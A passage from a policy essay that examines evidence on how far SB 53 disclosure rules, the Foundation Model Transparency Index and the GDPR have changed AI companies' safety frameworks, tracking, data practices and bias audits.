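A language model did much of the coding, which limits how far the exact figures can be trusted. A version of Claude made the first pass through all 710 commitments. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 found one error. Claude models coded the commitments again in later rounds, which led to further corrections, but no other person coded any of them independently. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. They agreed much less on whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The strict rate depends on that distinction, so the lenient rate of 30% is more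 reliable. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies in the study, although its two revisions came out close to the average.

The strict rate of silence did not fall after SB 53 took effect. It was 60% for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but there is good reason to expect little from it, because a company can give an excellent justification for changing its framework without listing what it changed. The EU's changelog requirement has the same weakness if a line such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive" is enough to meet it.

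The remedy seems to require little work, since Anthropic has already published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, for most of its revisions. Zhu checked one redline and found that it showed all five material changes, while the written summaries published with it did not mention two of them, by the strict measure. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, and its account of that revision did not mention dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change and its direction.

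### What companies leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

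Scores fell partly because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the index's questions and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy its training had used, but did not in 2025. Of the companies scored in both years, Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon lost only two.

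Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others. This is weak evidence that the Code makes companies more open, since open companies may be more willing to sign. The index offers better evidence that asking companies for information leads them to disclose more. In 2024, when its researchers first required companies to submit reports, companies made information public for the first time on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions. The 2025 scores were final before SB 53 took effect, so they can serve as a baseline for later editions.

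Even perfect compliance with SB 53 might not raise the scores much. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. SB 53's transparency reports require almost none of this information. The reports focus on risk assessments, which most companies already published in some form, though often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. If customers react like the people in experiments who lost trust in anyone who admitted using AI, companies also have a commercial reason to disclose as little as the law allows.

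### Conduct or only documents

Supporters of SB 53 don't expect publication alone to make models safe. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that writing rules too early may lock in bad policies, but writing them too late leaves people exposed. Disclosure gives lawmakers evidence in the meantime. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly values a law that leaves room to build later rules around demonstrated risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

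Another argument for disclosure is that it gives outsiders something to hold a company to. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into accountability that others can monitor and enforce. The complaint against OpenAI shows how this could work. Before 2026, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking its word, but now it can accuse the company of breaking the law. Auditors and journalists can also compare a published framework with what the company did.

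Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* takes the opposite view, that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". It compares the law with ten principles and finds that it fully meets none of them. The law lacks the mandatory audits, shutdown requirement and ban on dangerous releases in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Some of the ten principles, such as intellectual property rights in training data, have little to do with catastrophic risk, so the low marks partly reflect the breadth of the test. But the objection about intentions is serious because the company writes its own standard, interprets it and can change it.

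SB 53 may even reward companies for promising less. A company risks a penalty if it breaks a demanding commitment, but it can replace that commitment with a weaker one if it publishes the new text and a reason within 30 days. KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. There is no sign in Zhu's figures that the law made this worse, since weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in the revisions before it took effect and 72% afterwards.

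There is much less evidence about how disclosure duties have affected companies' conduct. The clearest change came after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, as The Next Web reports. Publicity may well have contributed to that decision, but it can't be attributed to SB 53, because the law didn't require anyone to disclose the incident. The known result so far of OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project is an explanation of what the framework meant.

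Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen outside evaluation. Zhu's list of changes would help evaluators too, because an auditor who reads only the current framework can't tell whether the company has weakened it without saying so, and will use the weaker version as the baseline. But SB 53 gives no official the power to reject a framework for being too weak, so even with a complete list of changes, California could not stop a company from lowering its standards.

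## What privacy rules have changed

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so researchers have had much longer to study it than California's SB 53. They have mostly measured how much data companies collect and how much companies spend on compliance. The law seems to have reduced data collection, though estimates of the effect vary greatly with the method used. These studies don't show whether decisions about people have become more accurate.

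### Slower growth in online tracking

Much of the evidence concerns trackers, software on websites that records what visitors do and often passes the information to other companies. In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024) compared 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019, using records of the trackers that real users encountered. They counted a website as European if its address ended in an EU country's code or if most of its visitors came from the EU.

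| Average trackers per website | Before the GDPR | After the GDPR | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU websites | 16.6 | 22.8 | 6.2 |
| Other websites | 9.3 | 19.4 | 10.1 |

Tracking grew on both EU websites and the others. If EU websites had added as many trackers as the others, they would have averaged 26.7 instead of 22.8. Miller and colleagues attribute this difference of about four trackers, or 14.8%, to the GDPR, with a margin of error from about one tracker to seven. More than half of the reduction came from trackers that both collect and share personal data, which worry privacy regulators most. The law had little effect on advertising trackers.

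This method assumes that both groups would have added the same number of trackers without the GDPR. But the other websites started with little more than half as many and may have been catching up, in which case the method would overstate the law's effect. Miller and colleagues tested the trends before May 2018 and found no sign of this problem. Some non-European websites probably also cut back on trackers because of the GDPR, which would make the method understate the effect. In a much larger sample of 29,735 websites, however, the reduction was only about one tracker per website, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

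Fines also seem to reduce tracking, at least for a while. Miller (2025), in *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?*, reports that websites used fewer trackers after Google was fined €50 million in 2019, but that tracking later rebounded.

### The same websites in ten countries

Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, compared places instead of periods. In January 2025, they loaded 525 globally popular websites from computers in ten countries, waited 60 seconds on each and did not click on any cookie banner. On the 420 websites that loaded everywhere, they counted connections to trackers:

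| Where the visitor was | Privacy rule | Enforcement, as graded by Yu and colleagues | Average tracker connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Consent before tracking | High | 4.2 |
| Spain | Consent before tracking | High | 5.3 |
| Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa | Consent before tracking | Low | Between Spain and Australia |
| South Korea | Consent before tracking | Medium | Between Spain and Australia |
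| Canada | Tracking until the user opts out | Medium | Between Spain and Australia |
| Australia | Tracking until the user opts out | Medium | 11.2 |
| California | Tracking until the user opts out | Medium | 11.7 |

Yu and colleagues found that the websites made 50.5% fewer connections for visitors in the two EU countries than for visitors elsewhere. This gap may have several causes, and they acknowledge that they can show only a correlation. Miller and colleagues instead estimated how much the GDPR changed tracking over time, so the difference between the two results isn't evidence that the law's effect has more than tripled since 2019.

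Yu and colleagues conclude that strong enforcement is essential. The table supports this only in part, because the most heavily tracked visitors were in places with medium enforcement, not low. Requiring websites to get consent first appears to help, and appears to help more when regulators enforce it. South Korea has such a requirement, yet 76% of its popular local websites connected to a tracker and under 2% showed a cookie banner. But the only two countries with high enforcement share the same EU law, so the comparison can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of the law's content.

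Many companies give stronger protection only where they have to. Of the 420 websites, 119 showed a cookie banner in all ten countries, while 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. Protection also depends on what visitors do. On a sample of 36 websites, German visitors who ignored the banner encountered 48.5% fewer trackers than those who accepted, but Miller reports that most people click "accept all".

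European regulators regularly impose fines. The law firm CMS had recorded 3,062 by March 2026 (*Enforcement Tracker Report*, 2026). Johnson (2022), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, found that most fines published by September 2022 were for €10,000 or less, while the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google.

### Costs to companies and a dispute over methods

Johnson's review covers economic research up to late 2022, most of which found that the GDPR harmed companies. Technology start-ups in the EU made 26% fewer deals with venture investors after the law took effect. In one survey, 74% of small and medium-sized organizations had spent more than $100,000 on compliance. The law generally hurt small companies more than large ones, and websites that cut back on outside technology suppliers tended to keep the largest ones. The GDPR may therefore have strengthened some of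 the large data companies it was partly meant to restrain.

Several studies found that websites dropped trackers in May 2018 but returned to their earlier numbers within months. Miller and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect, but they compared EU websites with others whose tracking was growing faster. The findings are compatible because a website can have more trackers than before the law and still have fewer than it would have had without it.

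Later research on ordinary businesses suggests that the costs are widespread but small for each company. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) compared EU companies with similar American ones, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than expected from the comparison. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law made data 22% more expensive to use. Because data are a small part of most companies' costs, this raised total production costs by 0.1% to 0.6%, or about €18 billion a year across the industries they studied.

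The fall in stored data is probably the best evidence that the GDPR changed what companies do internally, and keeping less data reduces what can be stolen. But the cloud records show how much data companies stored, not what it contained. A company might have deleted old customer profiles or records that somebody would later need to correct a mistake. The estimate also leaves out multinational companies, any lost innovation and the value of the privacy gained.

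The French data protection authority, CNIL, thinks this kind of research tends to make the law look worse than it is. Its paper *GDPR* (2025), written for an academic conference, points out that marketing researchers did most of the studies and concentrated on digital advertising, which depends unusually heavily on personal data. Results from that industry would exaggerate the costs to a factory or a hairdresser. CNIL adds that researchers may blame the law for the effects of decisions by large private companies. For example, one influential paper on apps that disappeared after the GDPR used data from Google's app store, which Google manages by its own rules.

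CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in defending it, but Johnson describes some of the same problems. The law covers nearly all of Europe and also affects companies elsewhere, which leaves few unaffected companies for comparison. Its effects can also be hard to measure because visitors who refuse consent disappear from a website's statistics. A drop in recorded visits may therefore mean that fewer people visited or that fewer agreed to be counted.

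CNIL also argues, less convincingly, that critics can't be right both that compliance is expensive and that enforcement is poor in the same country. Both could be true if cautious companies spend heavily on compliance while others ignore the law and are seldom caught. Weak enforcement would then put the companies that obey at a disadvantage, much as an unchecked disclosure duty does.

CNIL has better evidence for its claim that researchers have rarely measured the benefits. Johnson cites a survey of Polish students who valued four of the new data rights at €6.50 a month in total, and yearly surveys of Norwegian students that found no increase in their sense of control over their data. We can't infer much about the rest of Europe from either group.

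*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviews 125 studies of EU data protection law published up to March 2022. Most of the studies relied on self-reports or public documents. Li and colleagues criticize the wider debate for declaring the whole law a success or a failure, judging it mainly by its effect on the largest technology companies, and treating a result about one part, such as consent, as a verdict on the whole law. A later version, *Mapping the Empirical Literature of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (2025), sorts the evidence into awareness and trust, how the law operates, its side effects, and how clear its rules are. The tracker studies belong mostly to the second group. They provide little evidence on the right to correct a record, which matters more to someone wrongly refused a benefit.

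### What AI companies do with chats

People tell chatbots things they might not type into a search engine, and companies can use those conversations to train new models. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how AI companies explain such uses. They collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 companies in five countries, covering the period up to August 2025, and found 3,463 sentences that the companies had added, removed or changed.

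The AI companies' privacy policies were about 54% longer than those for traditional software, required college-level reading ability and used many vague words. Most edits added text, often about the data the companies themselves collect. Companies tended to update their policies when they launched products, and also in response to regulators, though usually after a delay. They sometimes replaced the name of a specific law with a broader phrase. Some clauses appeared in several companies' policies with only small changes.

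The default setting matters more than the length of a privacy policy, since a longer policy may be more complete but doesn't limit what the company may do. In 2025, the large American chatbot companies generally allowed themselves to train on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out, and many misunderstood what opting out or requesting deletion would achieve. The survey is small, but the cookie experiment also suggests that defaults matter. Germans who ignore a cookie banner get more privacy, unlike chatbot users who ignore their settings.

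The GDPR also applies to AI companies. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million after ruling that the company had processed ChatGPT users' data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly explained its practices. OpenAI said it would appeal. Such a ruling comes long after the company has collected the data and trained a model on it.

### The accuracy cost of differential privacy

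Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a model, would protect users who never open the settings, but it makes models less accurate. Domingo-Ferrer's figure of ten percentage points or more is for machine learning in general, not for a current language model. Google provided a closer comparison in 2025 with VaultGemma, a small language model that it trained from scratch with differential privacy. VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, which few companies would accept for their main product.

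Standard techniques against overfitting, in which a model learns its examples too exactly, might be enough to protect privacy. Domingo-Ferrer contrasts the researchers who found that only differential privacy completely stopped memorization with another team that preferred these standard techniques. That team found that they could offer a better balance of privacy, accuracy and training efficiency.

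The teams tested privacy differently. The first hid random strings of characters in the training data and tried to recover them. Domingo-Ferrer argues that this test makes models appear to leak more than they usually do, because random strings stand out and are easy to detect. But someone who describes a rare illness to a chatbot also stands out, so the harsher test may be more realistic for the people a leak would harm most.

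### When the company fails

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Creditors could then hope to sell its users' conversations. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the states' objection.

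In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to a court's approval. According to the company's own *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will receive user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The states' objection may have helped secure that exception, but the announcement alone isn't enough to establish this.

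US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data mainly when the sale would break the company's own privacy policy. Even then, a court can allow the sale after appointing an ombudsman to advise on its effects. An adult's protection therefore depends largely on a policy the company wrote itself, just as companies write their own safety frameworks under SB 53. A policy that lets the company transfer data in a sale offers little protection. European users are somewhat better protected, because the GDPR would also bind a buyer that offered them the service.

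These users needed a limit on who could obtain the chats, or a rule requiring the company to delete them. Human review would not have helped, because the company was not making a decision about any of the users that a reviewer could correct.

### Lawful data and wrong decisions

Privacy rules are the weakest substitute for human review for someone like the cleaner who lost a housing benefit. An audit or a clear refusal letter might reveal the double counting, but an agency can follow every rule on handling payroll records without anyone checking her wages.

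Apart from Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions, the parts of the GDPR that come closest to correcting a decision are the rights to see and correct personal data. The cleaner could ask the agency for her file, find the wrong income figure and demand a correction. But she would have to suspect a mistake first, and, as with an appeal, a human reviewer at the agency would have to check her payslips and reconsider the refusal. Johnson warns researchers not to assume that many people use these rights.

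Privacy rules can even make a mistake harder to find. Suppose the agency stores less data by deleting the individual payslips once the system has calculated a total. A thief would find less to steal, but a caseworker or auditor would see only the total, which looks plausible. The agency could avoid this by keeping the payslips until the appeal period ends.

### Harm that a reviewer cannot see

Privacy rules are most useful where there is no decision to review. Miller gives the example of a tracker that links someone's location to their visits to the Alcoholics Anonymous website. The person may never learn of the link, and no official has a file that would show it.

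Preventing collection is also more reliable than repairing the damage afterwards. Yu and colleagues point out that if a website never connects to a tracker, the tracker receives no data through that connection. A caseworker can reverse a refusal and pay the missing money, but an employer who has learned of a diagnosis through a leak will still know about it.

It is hard to count how often the rules prevent such harm. The GDPR requires companies to tell the regulator about a data breach within 72 hours. Johnson notes that this should encourage companies to prevent breaches but also to notice and report more of them, so the number of reported breaches could rise even as people's data became safer.

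### Audits that need sensitive data

The GDPR's special restrictions on data about ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation help to prevent discrimination, but they can also keep auditors from comparing groups to detect it. Comparing men with women is easier because sex isn't one of the specially restricted categories.

Auditors sometimes guess people's backgrounds from names or addresses, but wrong guesses make unequal treatment look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the agency wrongly refuses 20% of one and 10% of the other. If the auditor puts a random fifth of each group in the wrong one, the measured rates become 18% and 12%:

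0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

The true gap of ten percentage points appears as six, so the auditor needs a larger sample to detect it. Guessing also creates sensitive data, some of it false, about people who never provided any.

EU law deals with the conflict through the AI Act's narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias, which the AI Omnibus later widened. The original version, Article 10(5), applied to providers of high-risk systems and set several conditions:

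- other data, including artificial or anonymized data, would not do the job;
- the provider limits reuse of the data, protects them with strong security and controls who can see them;
- no other party receives the data or gets access to them;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended;
- the provider records why it needed the data.

These conditions reduce the risk that a bias check will turn into a permanent register of claimants' ethnicity. The ban on access by other parties is harder to reconcile with independent audits. Read literally, it would let the software company check its own product for bias but not give the data to an outside auditor, who would then have to rely on the company's calculations.

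The auditors of the Dutch student finance agency avoided this problem by getting group totals from the national statistics office. That worked because the Netherlands has detailed population records and the office was willing to help. A private employer's auditor may have neither, and job applicants often decline to state their race, as the New York audits found. For these audits, a public body could hold the sensitive data and calculate the refusal rates, so neither the employer nor the auditor would need to see an individual's answers.
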